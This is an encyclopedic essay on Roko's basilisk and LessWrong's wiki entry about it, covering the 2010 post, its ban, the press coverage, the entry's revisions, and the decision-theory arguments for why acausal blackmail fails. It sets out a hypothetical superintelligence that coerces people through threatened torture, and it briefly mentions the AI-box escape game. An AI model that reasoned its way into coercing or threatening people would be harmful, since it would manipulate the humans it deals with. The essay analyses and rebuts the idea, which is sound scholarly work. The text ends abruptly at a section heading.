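# The LessWrong Wiki's Entry on Roko's Basilisk: The Site's Own Account of the 2010 Post and the Ban

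## Roko's 2010 post, its deletion, and how outsiders reported it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who foresaw it and did too little to bring it about. A user called Roko proposed it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, decision-making and the future of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post within hours and banned the subject, and the ban lasted until October 2015. That month the site's wiki published its own article on the affair, *Roko's basilisk*. By then most people who knew the story had learned it elsewhere, chiefly from RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site that debunks pseudoscience and crank beliefs, and from the online magazine Slate.

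Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, started LessWrong in 2009. His research organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted the first AI far more intelligent than humans to be "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for an AI that preserves what humans value, and it asked for donations on that basis. Some of the forum's readers donated a great deal.

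In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal for a Friendly AI. Under CEV, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better, and pursue that. A fixed list of today's values would have left no room for moral progress. Yudkowsky has described the proposal as obsolete, but according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, people still discussed it as a plan for Friendly AI in 2010.

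Acausal trade is a supposed bargain between two parties who never communicate. Each can predict what the other would do in return for a given action, and each acts on that prediction. In acausal blackmail, a threat takes the place of the offer. Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, had written about acausal blackmail before Roko did, in a post that March. He drew on what Yudkowsky had told an SIAI workshop on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

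An information hazard is true or plausible information whose spread can cause harm. LessWrong's entry gives the examples of specifications for a dangerous technology, which could harm a society, and triggers of an anxiety disorder, which could harm a single person. In this context, a basilisk is information that harms whoever learns it.

### What Roko wrote

Copies of the post survived its deletion. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, cites one on RationalWiki in her 2018 article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, and others have circulated since.

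It was the second of a pair. The first, "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", which Roko posted on 22 July 2010, was about the strain that a supremely important cause puts on the people who serve it. If preventing the end of humanity matters more than anything else, a conscientious person owes it nearly everything, which leaves little for partners and families. According to RationalWiki's article, the partners of some SIAI donors had threatened to leave them over the couple's money. The line that its editors quote in support is vaguer. It says that someone important in the movement was under pressure from a partner "to participate less", and the editors acknowledge in a footnote that it does not mention money.

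Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" the next day. The post was full of the forum's jargon, and the punishment that made it famous was only one part of it.

Roko imagined a "positive singularity", an explosion of machine intelligence that benefits humanity and produces a "singleton", one superintelligent system that follows CEV. Each day before the singleton exists, people die whom it could have saved, more than 150,000 of them in RationalWiki's retelling. It would therefore have good reason to want to exist sooner, and people in the past could have brought that about by giving more money. Roko suggested that the singleton "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (dangers to humanity's survival or its whole future) and who gave less than all their disposable income. How such a threat could influence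 people before the singleton exists depends on the unusual decision theories that Yudkowsky and others had been developing on the forum.

The threat fell on a small group, drawn from those already trying to reduce existential risk ("say, the least generous half"), for whom the future would be a living hell. People who had never thought about the matter could expect the same future to be one of "fun and plenty". Giving more out of fear was no protection, because the AI was "even more likely to want to punish" a donor who had followed the reasoning that far. According to LessWrong's entry, this was because such people were more likely to model the AI accurately in their heads, and the threat works only on someone who can model the agent behind it. Roko granted that all this would be unjust, and called it the sort of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

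Roko then offered donors a way out, the quantum billionaire scheme. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had championed on LessWrong, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch of reality, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. Roko proposed buying a ticket after firmly committing to give all the winnings to AI research. The buyer would lose the price of the ticket in nearly every branch but become an enormously rich donor in a few, and the AI would count the bargain as kept. The scheme also involved acausal deals with unfriendly AIs in other branches. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

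It is less clear how likely Roko thought the danger was. A commenter objected that even a probability of one in a billion was too high for an AI of this kind. Roko replied, "Why so small?" and argued that, with 10<sup>50</sup> future lives at stake, even so small a chance could outweigh everything else.

Roko also argued in the comments that the scenario gave SIAI a reason to drop CEV as the goal of a Friendly AI and choose "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". According to LessWrong's entry, his purpose was to use Yudkowsky's decision theory to attack CEV, Yudkowsky's proposed goal for AI.

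### The deletion, the ban and the name

Yudkowsky replied in the thread, partly in capitals, calling Roko an idiot and announcing that he was banning the post. According to RationalWiki, he removed the post and all the comments under it within four hours. In the notice he left, which Singler reproduces in *Don't read this post* (2016), he blamed the post for "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and told users to stop discussing the topic. LessWrong's entry attributes the ban to a general site policy against spreading potential information hazards.

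Roko deleted all his other posts and comments and left. He came back briefly that December under the name "Formallyknownasroko" to say that he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to the post, or the link that first got him interested in the singularity. He estimated the small probability involved at about 1 in 500.

Enforcement was uneven. Users kept alluding to the subject, sometimes too indirectly for an outsider to follow, and moderators occasionally deleted comments in bulk, leaving pages full of "comment deleted". In December 2010 a user called waitingforgodel tried to pressure Yudkowsky with a threat. Each time he saw moderators censor a post, he said, he would email right-wing bloggers in the hope of provoking harmful regulation that would slightly raise the risk of a global catastrophe. People on the forum took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky did not give way.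 According to RationalWiki, the deleted discussions consisted largely of arguments against Roko's idea, so readers who were frightened of it lost the material most likely to calm them.

For some months people on LessWrong spoke of "the Forbidden Post". The lasting name grew out of a comment in the original thread, where the user jimrandomh compared Roko's idea to the deadly image in "BLIT", a science fiction story that David Langford published in 1988. In that story, as Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* summarises it, a man paints the image on a wall as an act of terrorism, and it kills viewers by forcing their minds into thoughts that no human mind can think. Langford called such an image a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that could kill with a glance. On 13 February 2011 another user, cousin_it, combined the word with Roko's username in a comment on an unrelated book draft, producing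 "Roko's basilisk". Google searches for the phrase picked up only towards the end of 2012. About two and a half years after the post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored discussion thread on Reddit and tried to rename the idea "the Babyfucker", but that name did not catch on.

### How the story left LessWrong

The first outside report recorded in LessWrong's entry appeared a few months after the deletion, when an anonymous editor added a short, badly spelled paragraph to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong. The editor wrote that one idea was so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it for everyone's sanity, and that knowing the idea made it more likely to come true, adding "Yes they really do believe that".

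RationalWiki was then about the only place on the internet where anyone discussed the matter openly. According to its editors, worried LessWrong readers began emailing them for help coping with an idea they could not discuss on their own forum. Partly in response, the editors wrote a separate article that ends with a long section for people who are afraid of the basilisk. In it, they explain how many unlikely assumptions would all have to be true for the threat to be real, advise readers to spend time with people outside the LessWrong world, and suggest a therapist for those who know the fear is baseless but still feel it.

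RationalWiki's longer article was more careful than the anonymous paragraph. A copy from March 2021 states that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky holds the basilisk to be true, but that "they do advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it". These premises include the coming of an all-powerful AI, a utilitarianism that does arithmetic on tiny probabilities and vast stakes, the view that a simulation of a person is that person, many-worlds physics, and acausal trade. The article also states that "some denizens of LessWrong" take the argument quite seriously, and that some people familiar with the site's ideas have suffered serious distress even while fairly sure that the problem is silly. According to the article, some posters have tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no future AI could rebuild and torture them.

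The last two of those claims were in place well before 2021. A user of the community weblog MetaFilter pasted them at the top of a thread on 15 June 2014, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), and the replies suggest how the story struck people who were new to it. Many compared the AI to God and the argument to Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God as a precaution. One of the most popular comments compared LessWrong's claim to rationality with Scientologists' claim to science. Another commenter was astonished, having thought the site was "a pretty low-key forum for discussing cognitive biases". One user objected that the thread was judging a community by its worst episode. Another, Jonathan Livengood, tried to evaluate the argument instead of laughing at it, and could not see how several parts of it fit together.

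A month later, the story reached a much larger readership when Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" on 17 July 2014. Its subtitle asked why "techno-futurists" were so freaked out. In a passage that LessWrong's entry reprints, Auerbach explained that the AI need not be likely at all, because anyone committed to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory made the blackmail more likely by thinking about it. He did not claim that LessWrong expected the basilisk to come. By his account, Yudkowsky suppressed the topic because he thought the idea itself was dangerous. Auerbach also wrote that "at least some of the LessWrong members do believe all of the above", and that for them the basilisk was "quite literally forbidden knowledge". He said readers who did not share those theories had nothing to fear. The basilisk worried him less, he wrote, than people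 who believed they had "transcended conventional morality".

Business Insider published its own article in August. On August 7, Yudkowsky wrote about the affair at length on Reddit, but LessWrong's ban was still in place.

Then, on 21 November, the webcomic xkcd, which has a large following among programmers and scientists, published its 1,450th strip. It was about the AI-box experiment, a role-playing game in which one player acts as an imprisoned AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. The basilisk appeared only in the text that pops up when a reader hovers over the picture, but that was enough to send people searching for it. In a LessWrong thread titled *Today's xkcd*, one user wrote that RationalWiki's page seemed "pretty solidly on top" of Google's results, then welcomed any xkcd readers who had found the forum and directed them to Yudkowsky's own comments for a better idea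 of what was going on. Another user wrote that Yudkowsky's reaction had probably introduced a hundred more people to the basilisk, that it had tarred the site's reputation, and that anyone who knew how censorship works on the internet could have seen this coming.

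## How the wiki entry was written, revised and cited

The LessWrong thread about the xkcd strip, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, drew 234 comments, although the ban was still in force. Several were about where a newcomer could find LessWrong's side of the story, and there was no good answer. Yudkowsky had explained himself in scattered Reddit comments. The moderators of Reddit's xkcd forum had just removed one of them as antagonistic, and later restored an edited version. A user called maxikov complained that an official position "buried in comments with long chains of references" would never sound as convincing as a well-formatted article, even a misleading one.

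Others in the thread wanted LessWrong to have its own page. One thought it should explain and defang the basilisk and admit that Yudkowsky's reaction had been wrong, without jargon, sarcasm or hurt feelings. Brillyant thought a page might work, or might just be "more fodder for critics". V_V thought Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people were learning about the basilisk from RationalWiki, since he had censored the subject for years.

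The page appeared less than a year later. Rob Bensinger (2015) announced it on 5 October in a LessWrong post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He hoped it would make people rely less on "speculation or reconstruction". He put much of the blame for the existing stories on LessWrong's moderation, because the ban had given members little chance to say what they thought. Most of the post is about mistakes he saw in outside coverage.

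Bensinger announced the end of the ban almost in passing, in the last paragraph of his post. He wrote that it "isn't in effect anymore", so readers were welcome to send people to his post or to the wiki page, though moderators could still delete particularly low-quality discussions. He did not say who had ended the ban or when, so it may have lapsed some time before October 2015, which is the date of his announcement and the one usually given for the ban's end.

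Bensinger called the wiki page new, and he was probably right. The people who asked for such a page in November 2014 evidently knew of none. RationalWiki's editors, who had no reason to favour LessWrong, also date the official page to October 2015. An earlier stub may have existed and been forgotten, but there is no evidence of one.

There is good evidence that Rob Bensinger was the main author of the wiki entry, though other people could and did edit the page. He did not claim in his announcement post to have written it, but LessWrong's page history has the line "Created by Rob Bensinger", and a commenter on the announcement praised "your thorough and even-handed wiki entry". When another commenter pressed him on a point of decision theory, Bensinger replied that the wiki page dealt with it and that he hadn't copied the full article into his post.

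### What the entry contains

LessWrong's entry opens with three paragraphs summarizing what the basilisk is, why the site's users rejected it, and how the ban backfired. In the long background section that follows, Bensinger introduces Roko's argument as a combination of two academic subjects, Newcomblike problems and normative uncertainty. Newcomblike problems are puzzles in which an agent's choice is correlated with something it does not cause, such as the choice of an exact copy. Normative uncertainty concerns how to act when unsure what is right. Readers who came from Slate's article on the "most terrifying thought experiment" found an explanation of game theory with diagrams.

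The next section restates the threat with two imaginary agents, Alice and Bob, and quotes the central paragraph of Roko's post. Several paragraphs by Yudkowsky, taken from Reddit in 2014, then explain why the threat fails. The quantum billionaire scheme, Roko's actual proposal to donors, is missing.

The section "Topic moderation and response" covers the ban. It quotes Yudkowsky's angry 2010 comment at length, with the original capitals. Bensinger deserves credit for including it, since leaving it out would have been more comfortable. The section then quotes RationalWiki's first paragraph on the affair, a long extract from Slate, and a second long extract from Yudkowsky's explanations on Reddit. Bensinger gives Yudkowsky far more space than anyone else he quotes, and Roko little more than a paragraph.

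The entry ends with "Big-picture questions" about whether a formally specified agent could resist blackmail, how a community should handle information hazards, and whether "weird" philosophical topics are a liability for people who teach or do research.

The lesson about information hazards is to be careful about visibly censoring anything, because people want what they have been told is forbidden. Bensinger compared such information to links to shock sites and creepypasta (horror stories that people copy around the internet), which spread partly through curiosity and partly because people enjoy pranking each other. A real hazard might spread the same way, so someone who holds one should think twice before being seen to suppress it. The entry quotes an academic paper on information hazards, which advises that in many cases "the best response is no response". Bensinger still saw some point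 in secrecy. It is often impossible to take something back from a busy website, so dangerous information may need more care before it gets out. He also warned against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

That last caution matters more than its place in the entry suggests. Houshalter, commenting on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, pointed out that people only hear about censorship when it fails, so for all anyone knew it worked 99% of the time. Houshalter's example was a bot on Reddit's technology forum that removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Houshalter also declared the Streisand effect (the tendency of suppression to draw attention) false, which doesn't follow. But the objection to the sample is sound, so the entry supports only the narrower lesson that *conspicuous* censorship is risky.

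In October 2019, TomR argued on LessWrong's discussion page for the entry that such things should not be kept quiet at all. Secrecy, in TomR's view, assumes that nobody else will have the same thought, and that the bad outcome is certain and nobody can prevent or soften it. But secrecy doesn't require the first assumption, because keeping an idea from most people, or delaying it for a few years, could be worth the trouble even if somebody else was bound to think of it.

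The section on "weirdness points" starts from an essay by Peter Hurford, who argued that listeners will tolerate only so much strangeness from one person, so people should choose carefully which unusual views to promote. If someone argues for veganism, anarchism and mind-body dualism all at once, a sceptical listener will decide that this person just has odd beliefs and won't consider any of the three. According to LessWrong's entry, the basilisk was a case of this, because long-term AI safety and acausal trade are each highly unusual and even stranger together.

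Bensinger then gave the other side, citing Ozy Frantz's reply that looking weird can attract an audience open to unconventional ideas. Frantz argued that a writer who carefully appears normal and then passionately defends insects will only seem to have suddenly gone crazy. The entry also includes Katja Grace's more complicated view, from which Bensinger concluded that the right amount of normality depends on a community's goals and members. The basilisk might put off conventional computer scientists but still attract people who like unorthodox ideas.

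On 29 December 2015, a wiki editor called Greenrd asked on the discussion page why weirdness points came up "here, of all places", when everyone knew the basilisk to be invalid. Greenrd also asked whether the message was that nobody should use it as a conversation starter about AI risk, and said they might remove or move the section unless someone made the reason more explicit. The section was still in place in 2026.

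Greenrd had a point, because someone who wants to know what happened in 2010 has little use for advice on how AI safety advocates should manage their image. The section makes more sense as a discussion among LessWrong members, which is awkward in a page that Bensinger was also offering to outsiders.

### How the text changed

The most serious factual correction dates from before September 2020. An early version of the entry named David Gerard, a RationalWiki system administrator, as the author of the short, badly spelled paragraph that first mentioned the basilisk on that site. LessWrong's page history shows that somebody later replaced "RationalWiki sysadmin David Gerard" with "an anonymous editor" and changed the next sentence, about what the writer had inferred from Yudkowsky's comments, to match.

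Gerard may have seemed a likely candidate because he had taken part in the thread under Roko's post. Still, a page meant to reduce speculation had attributed a garbled paragraph and a mistaken inference to a named person from the rival site.

By September 2020 the entry had lost its quotations, perhaps when LessWrong moved its old wiki onto the main site. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, who edits as Swimmer963, restored them on 22 September in version 1.12.0, according to LessWrong's version history. The restored text added 14,727 characters, a large share of the article. While the quotations were missing, the entry gave readers only its own account, with no passages from Roko, Yudkowsky, RationalWiki or Slate to compare it with.

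At some point an unknown contributor had also added "proofs" that the basilisk was already torturing its opponents. The contributor reasoned that nobody felt anguish about the basilisk before it existed, but worried people now have a sense of impending doom, which is itself torture. The site administrator habryka almost certainly removed this passage in version 1.13.0, on 16 February 2021, because that edit cut exactly 250 characters, the length of the passage.

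The entry's theory changed on 11 July 2022, when Quintin Pope added a section called "Utility function inverters" in version 1.15.0. The term refers to agents that threaten to bring about the opposite of what their victims want. Pope drew on remarks in which Yudkowsky argued that rational agents should firmly oppose such tactics. According to the section itself, Yudkowsky had been discussing the race to commit oneself first in a negotiation, not Roko's basilisk.

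A month later, Bensinger rewrote the summary's discussion of decision theory in version 1.16.0, dated 12 August 2022. LessWrong's older summary said it was "not clear" whether theories that let an agent carry out acausal threats could themselves be blackmailed. According to LessWrong's record of the change, the new summary says that the ability to carry out such threats "doesn't imply" that the theories can be blackmailed. Bensinger also softened the claim that torture would be a waste of resources because an AI that already exists can't affect the probability of its own existence, writing instead that the AI will see torture as a waste "by default".

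Neither of them changed the summary's paragraph on the ban and the outside reaction to it, which reads the same in 2026 as it did before Bensinger's rewrite.

Later edits were mostly repairs. By November 2022 the page was full of stray backslashes and broken links. A user who cleaned it up counted 42 bad links and 64 damaged quotation marks. LessWrong's history lists the main clean-up as version 1.19.0, by Aprillion, on 30 November. The latest version listed there, 1.20.1 of 7 July 2025, only moved the images to a different host. By June 2026 the entry still had all its original parts plus Pope's section. Below the entry, readers had posted their own variants, including an AI that rewards its helpers and leaves everyone else alone. Habryka had asked people to take new ideas to the site's open discussion thread and keep the page for comments on the entry itself.

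### Who has relied on it

Beth Singler was among the first scholars to use the entry. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* she treats the basilisk as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns among people who consider themselves secular. She is interested in the tension between the community's open derision of religion and its talk of a future being with its own intentions. Her reference list includes the 2016 version of the wiki entry, along with Slate, RationalWiki and several of Yudkowsky's comments.

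Her account differs from LessWrong's. She writes in her abstract that the thought experiment caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, while according to the entry's summary, users broadly rejected it. Both could be true, but they give readers very different impressions.

Wikipedia has leaned on the entry more heavily. Its editors turned their own article on the basilisk into a redirect after a deletion debate in 2021, and had restored it by late 2022. In Wikipedia's article as it stood in March 2026, the entry is the first reference and supports twelve separate passages. They cover:

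- the definition of the basilisk and its origin on LessWrong;
- the content of Roko's post, including the AI's motive and the reasoning about agents who know each other's source code;
- Yudkowsky's worries about nightmares and about a version of the argument that might work, and the five-year ban;
- the attention that the ban attracted, and the site's later acknowledgement of the post;
- a remark by the LessWrong user Gwern that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously.

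Nearly all of these passages have a second source, most often Slate. The entry is the only source for the statement that the post brought LessWrong far more attention than before and that the site has since acknowledged it.

Wikipedia's article has a more troubling sentence, "Reports of panicked users were later dismissed as exaggerations or inconsequential", which leaves out who dismissed them. It cites the LessWrong entry, an article in Vice, and a Reddit comment by Yudkowsky. The LessWrong entry and the comment come from the side that the reports embarrassed, but a reader who doesn't check the footnotes would take the sentence for an outside judgment.

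Wikipedia's reference also dates the entry to 5 October 2015, but the archived copy it links to is from 24 March 2022. That copy is a later version of the page Bensinger announced, and it predates Pope's section and the rewritten summary.

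## The argument as the entry explains it, and why it says the threat fails

Bensinger began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In LessWrong's entry, they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing.

Now suppose a player faces an exact copy of themselves. Both will make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each, and cooperating is better. Causal decision theory (CDT), the view that an agent should choose the act with the best effects, still recommends defecting. A CDT player treats the copy's move as a fixed fact. Defecting then earns $15 instead of $10 if the copy cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if it defects. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and get $1 each.

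Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) to do better. A TDT player considers what would happen if its reasoning led it to cooperate. The copy is going through the same reasoning, so it would cooperate too, and each would get $10. According to the entry, players who are not copies can also cooperate if both run TDT and have common knowledge of this (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on). The cryptographer Wei Dai later developed updateless decision theory (UDT). In its standard form, an agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might observe, and follows it whatever it then observes.

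In neither theory do the players have to meet, or even be alive at the same time. Roko's argument depends on that.

### Alice and Bob

In Bensinger's restatement of the threat, Alice knows the exact source code of Bob, a program that would run after her time. The code shows that he will produce things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If she is also certain that Bob will exist one day, she seems to have a reason to pay him now.

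A CDT Bob couldn't pressure Alice. By the time he exists, she has either paid or not paid, and nothing he does can change that. He would therefore save his resources, and Alice would know this from reading his code.

A Bob who uses TDT or UDT seemingly can threaten Alice. Because she models Bob accurately, she has in effect a copy of his source code in her head. The copy makes the same choice about punishment that Bob would, and she bases her decision on that choice. A UDT Bob might therefore punish her even after finding that she left him nothing, because he follows the policy that looked best before he found out.

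But Bob's threat differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where both players gain from cooperating. Alice gains nothing from the threat, and would have been better off as someone nobody bothers to threaten. Bob's ability to commit to a punishment doesn't show that she should give in.

In Roko's scenario, Alice is a donor in 2010 and Bob is the future AI. The donor has no source code to read and cannot be certain which AI, if any, will exist.

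### Why the threat should fail

Most of the entry's case against the basilisk comes from a comment Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that the most blatant obstacle is that a future AI has no incentive to carry out the threat, because punishing people uses up resources and can't cause them to have behaved differently in the past. He immediately added that this objection depends on causal decision theory (CDT), and that most people who reject CDT's verdict on the prisoner's dilemma, including himself, have implicitly challenged the objection too.

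The objection also has a gap, even in purely causal terms. In another comment on the entry's discussion page, TomR made an exception for an AI that is "seeking to establish credibility". Such an AI could punish past refusers to frighten living people into obedience. But that would be ordinary intimidation, which Roko's all-powerful AI would hardly need.

Some invented numbers illustrate the incentives. Suppose that a target's compliance is worth 100 to the blackmailer, that punishing a refuser costs 10, and that the target complies with probability *p*. (Compliance here means help that the target would not have given without the threat.) A blackmailer who always punishes refusers comes out ahead only if

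100*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/11.

The blackmailer gains on average if the target has more than about a 9% chance of giving in, but loses 10 on every threat if the target always refuses.

The threshold depends heavily on the figure of 10 for the resources that punishment uses. A superintelligence might need very few, and at 0.1 the threshold drops to 1 in 1,001. So the objection that torture would waste resources is weaker than it sounds.

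Yudkowsky's better objection was that a blackmailer would much rather have its victims believe the threat and then not carry it out. In the illustration, a bluffer gains 100*p* and loses nothing on punishment. If the target can't tell a bluffer from a real punisher, both get the same compliance, but the real punisher ends up worse off by 10(1 − *p*). It does worse whenever *p* is below 1, however few resources the punishment takes. An AI has a reason to punish only if its victims could have detected a bluff.

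Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. Two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other might manage it. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a set of answers for frightened readers, a LessWrong moderator wrote more bluntly that a human vaguely imagining a future AI is not simulating one, and that the moderator would want "at least a planet-sized brain" before trying.

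Yudkowsky wrote that there were other obstacles, but he kept them to himself in case someone found a way around the ones he had given, so nobody else can assess them. He also denied that an AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would behave like this, since torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values. That is a good answer to Roko's original version, but it doesn't cover AIs with other goals.

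The remaining objection is that the best general response to blackmail, as Bensinger wrote, appears to be a credible commitment never to give in, even when giving in would do the target less harm at the time. This commitment gives blackmailers little reason to try, just as a reputation for keeping agreements attracts trading partners. UDT fits this advice well, because a UDT agent already chooses between policies. Yudkowsky had sketched the same position in his angry reply to Roko in 2010, where he said to accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore the blackmail.

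### Blackmail, bargaining and the $6 demand

A rule against giving in to blackmail needs a definition of blackmail. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which two players must agree on how to split $100, or both get nothing. An AI that has rewritten its own goals so that it won't settle for less than $80 has an advantage, at least until it meets another AI that has done the same. The demand for $80 looks close to blackmail, but it is hard to say what separates it from a reasonable request for $50, or from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

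An agent that has to apply the rule to everyone it deals with will meet harder cases than torture for failing to donate.

In a passage that another editor added to the entry in 2022, Yudkowsky suggests a way to manage without a sharp definition. Somebody demands $6 out of $10 and threatens to leave both sides with nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he agrees with a probability just under 5/6. The demander can then expect slightly less than $5 (6 × 5/6) and would have done better to ask for half. Yudkowsky still gets his $4 most of the time. By the same reasoning, he would agree to a demand for $9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

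The rest of the entry uses a different policy. Yudkowsky usually pays the person demanding $6, while Bensinger advises never paying a blackmailer. Both policies aim to make the demand unprofitable. By the logic of the $6 case, the target in the illustration above could comply with a probability just under 1/11 and the threat would still lose money. Flat refusal has the practical advantage that the target doesn't need to know what the punishment costs.

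Yudkowsky made these remarks about commitment races rather than the basilisk. Daniel Kokotajlo had described such races in a 2019 LessWrong post, *The Commitment Races problem*. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels, they crash. Agents who care only about the consequences of their choices have a similar reason to commit early, before they have thought very hard.

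Kokotajlo's example is awkward for the entry because the trouble comes from resistance to bullying. Two AIs each commit to resisting and heavily punishing any bully, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Years later they meet, and each sees the other's reasonable demand as an attack. They end up in an all-out war that neither would have chosen. Yudkowsky replied that only agents who act like idiots when somebody appears committed would get into such a race. He expected the correct version of his $6 reasoning to extend to every case, but did not say what that version was.

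*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Within days the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, and now defended the proposal only as a way to stop small clashes between commitments from turning into disasters.

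### What anyone has proved

Bensinger acknowledged that little of this is settled. According to LessWrong's entry, UDT is not fully formalized, and nobody has formally defined a "blackmail-free equilibrium", a stable state in which blackmail doesn't happen. Nor has anyone demonstrated that TDT or UDT agents would give in to blackmail. If they did, he added, this would suggest that those theories are not the best ones. That is a sensible standard for designing a decision theory, but it isn't evidence about what an agent running an existing theory would do.

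*Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a post on Freethought Blogs, puts the difficulty more strongly and calls TDT "more of an aspiration". Yudkowsky described TDT in a 120-page paper but, according to the post, never constructed it in enough detail to determine what a TDT agent would do in a particular case. Yudkowsky has been more confident, writing in a comment reprinted in RationalWiki's article that his decision theories "say that rational agents ignore blackmail threats".

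Bensinger's August 2022 rewording of the summary concerned this question, changing "not clear" in LessWrong's older version to "doesn't imply." The new sentence is correct and sounds reassuring, but it is a smaller claim that rules out one bad inference and leaves the old uncertainty unresolved.

His softer wording about torture as a waste of resources was a clear improvement, because the older text assumed the causal view, which Roko's argument disputes. The words "by default" allow for an AI that reasons differently.

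Two papers from Yudkowsky's institute go further than the entry. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which Bensinger recommended as further reading, describes a blackmailer who deploys a computer virus and demands money. Under CDT, an agent should pay once the virus is out, but anyone building an agent for such a world should build one that refuses. An agent that chooses between policies avoids this conflict because refusing is the best policy, and the agent follows it.

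Yudkowsky and Soares then worked through a similar case in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents a successor to TDT. A blackmailer predicts how his victim, Fiona, will respond to a threat, and threatens her only if she is going to pay. Fiona reasons that she will lose $1,000 if she is going to pay but will not be threatened if she is going to refuse, so she decides to refuse and is never threatened.

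The paper also includes a version in which the blackmailer sometimes makes a mistake. A Fiona who refuses still faces blackmail 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average, which implies a harm of $1 million whenever a threat is carried out. A Fiona who pays always loses $1,000, so refusing saves her only $100 on average. At an error rate of 0.1%, the two choices would be equally good, and above that Fiona should pay. With a harm of $10 million and the original error rate, refusing would cost her $9,000 on average.

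So functional decision theory doesn't support refusing every threat, however severe. Endless torture is far worse than losing $10 million, and someone who fears the basilisk could accept everything in the paper and still ask how often an AI would punish people who were never going to comply. The answer has to come from Yudkowsky's other objections, which concern bluffing and how little humans know about any future AI.

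### The argument that it might work on humans

On 26 April 2026 a LessWrong user called Horosphere published a post arguing that the basilisk may work on humans after all. Its score fell to −8. Horosphere's main complaint, which was fair, was that LessWrong's users agree that the basilisk fails but disagree about why.

Horosphere dropped CEV from the scenario, so that any superintelligence that wanted to exist could have the motive. This avoids the objection that a benevolent AI wouldn't torture anyone. Horosphere also argued that a person needs to model only the superintelligence's reasoning about whether to punish, not its whole mind, and that humans can follow that reasoning because they came up with it.

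Some support for this comes from an argument by the researcher Andrew Critch, which the moderator who wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* also recommended. Critch expects that agents would reach acausal agreements through short proofs about each other, because simulations take so much computation. If he is right, the lack of a planet-sized brain may not be enough to show that the threat fails. His own conclusion was comforting, however. He expects many civilizations to converge on shared norms, by a process much like moral philosophy, and advises against fixating on one hostile partner.

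Horosphere's reply still leaves the problem of bluffing, because a human can understand an argument for punishment without knowing that a particular AI will act on it. Horosphere considered an AI that works through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result, and answered that in this case the human was mistaken to find the argument sound. But no human can check. One critic wanted the reasoning to be explicit enough for a computer program, so that others could examine each step. Horosphere had not tried this, partly to avoid becoming "more deeply entangled".

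It is also unclear which AI to obey. A commenter in an older LessWrong thread, *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, pointed out that people can imagine any number of future punishers with different demands, like the many possible gods in Pascal's wager. Horosphere thought that AIs capable of acausal deals would cooperate instead of competing for human obedience. Perhaps they would, but that is no reason to think they would agree to punish people who failed to build them.

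The same thread began with a different challenge, which doesn't involve blackmail. It compares two theories. In the first, one person in 10,000 ever wonders whether to create simulated people and punish those who refuse to do likewise. In the second, somebody has already filled the universe with simulated people wondering just that. Anyone who has the thought should then count it as evidence, by a factor of 10,000, for being in a simulation. But, as the author admitted, the same calculation favours any theory in which the universe is full of people thinking one's current thought. It also leaves out how likely such a universe was to begin with.

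Horosphere's case shows a limit to the entry's advice. They wrote that even if they could contribute to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, they wouldn't do so "because of the basilisk". A policy of refusing all blackmail protects people who follow it, but some frightened people don't follow it, and for them *p* may be well above 1/11. They are still protected, because an AI that gets their compliance through fear alone gains nothing by also spending resources on the punishment.

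That protection depends on human ignorance, and it might not last. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed with Yudkowsky that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about the period after advanced AI exists, when both parties could be AIs.

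## The entry's historical claims checked against the record

Bensinger wanted the entry to replace speculation about what happened in 2010. Enough of the original discussion survives, in copies and in later threads, to check what he wrote.

### How users received the argument

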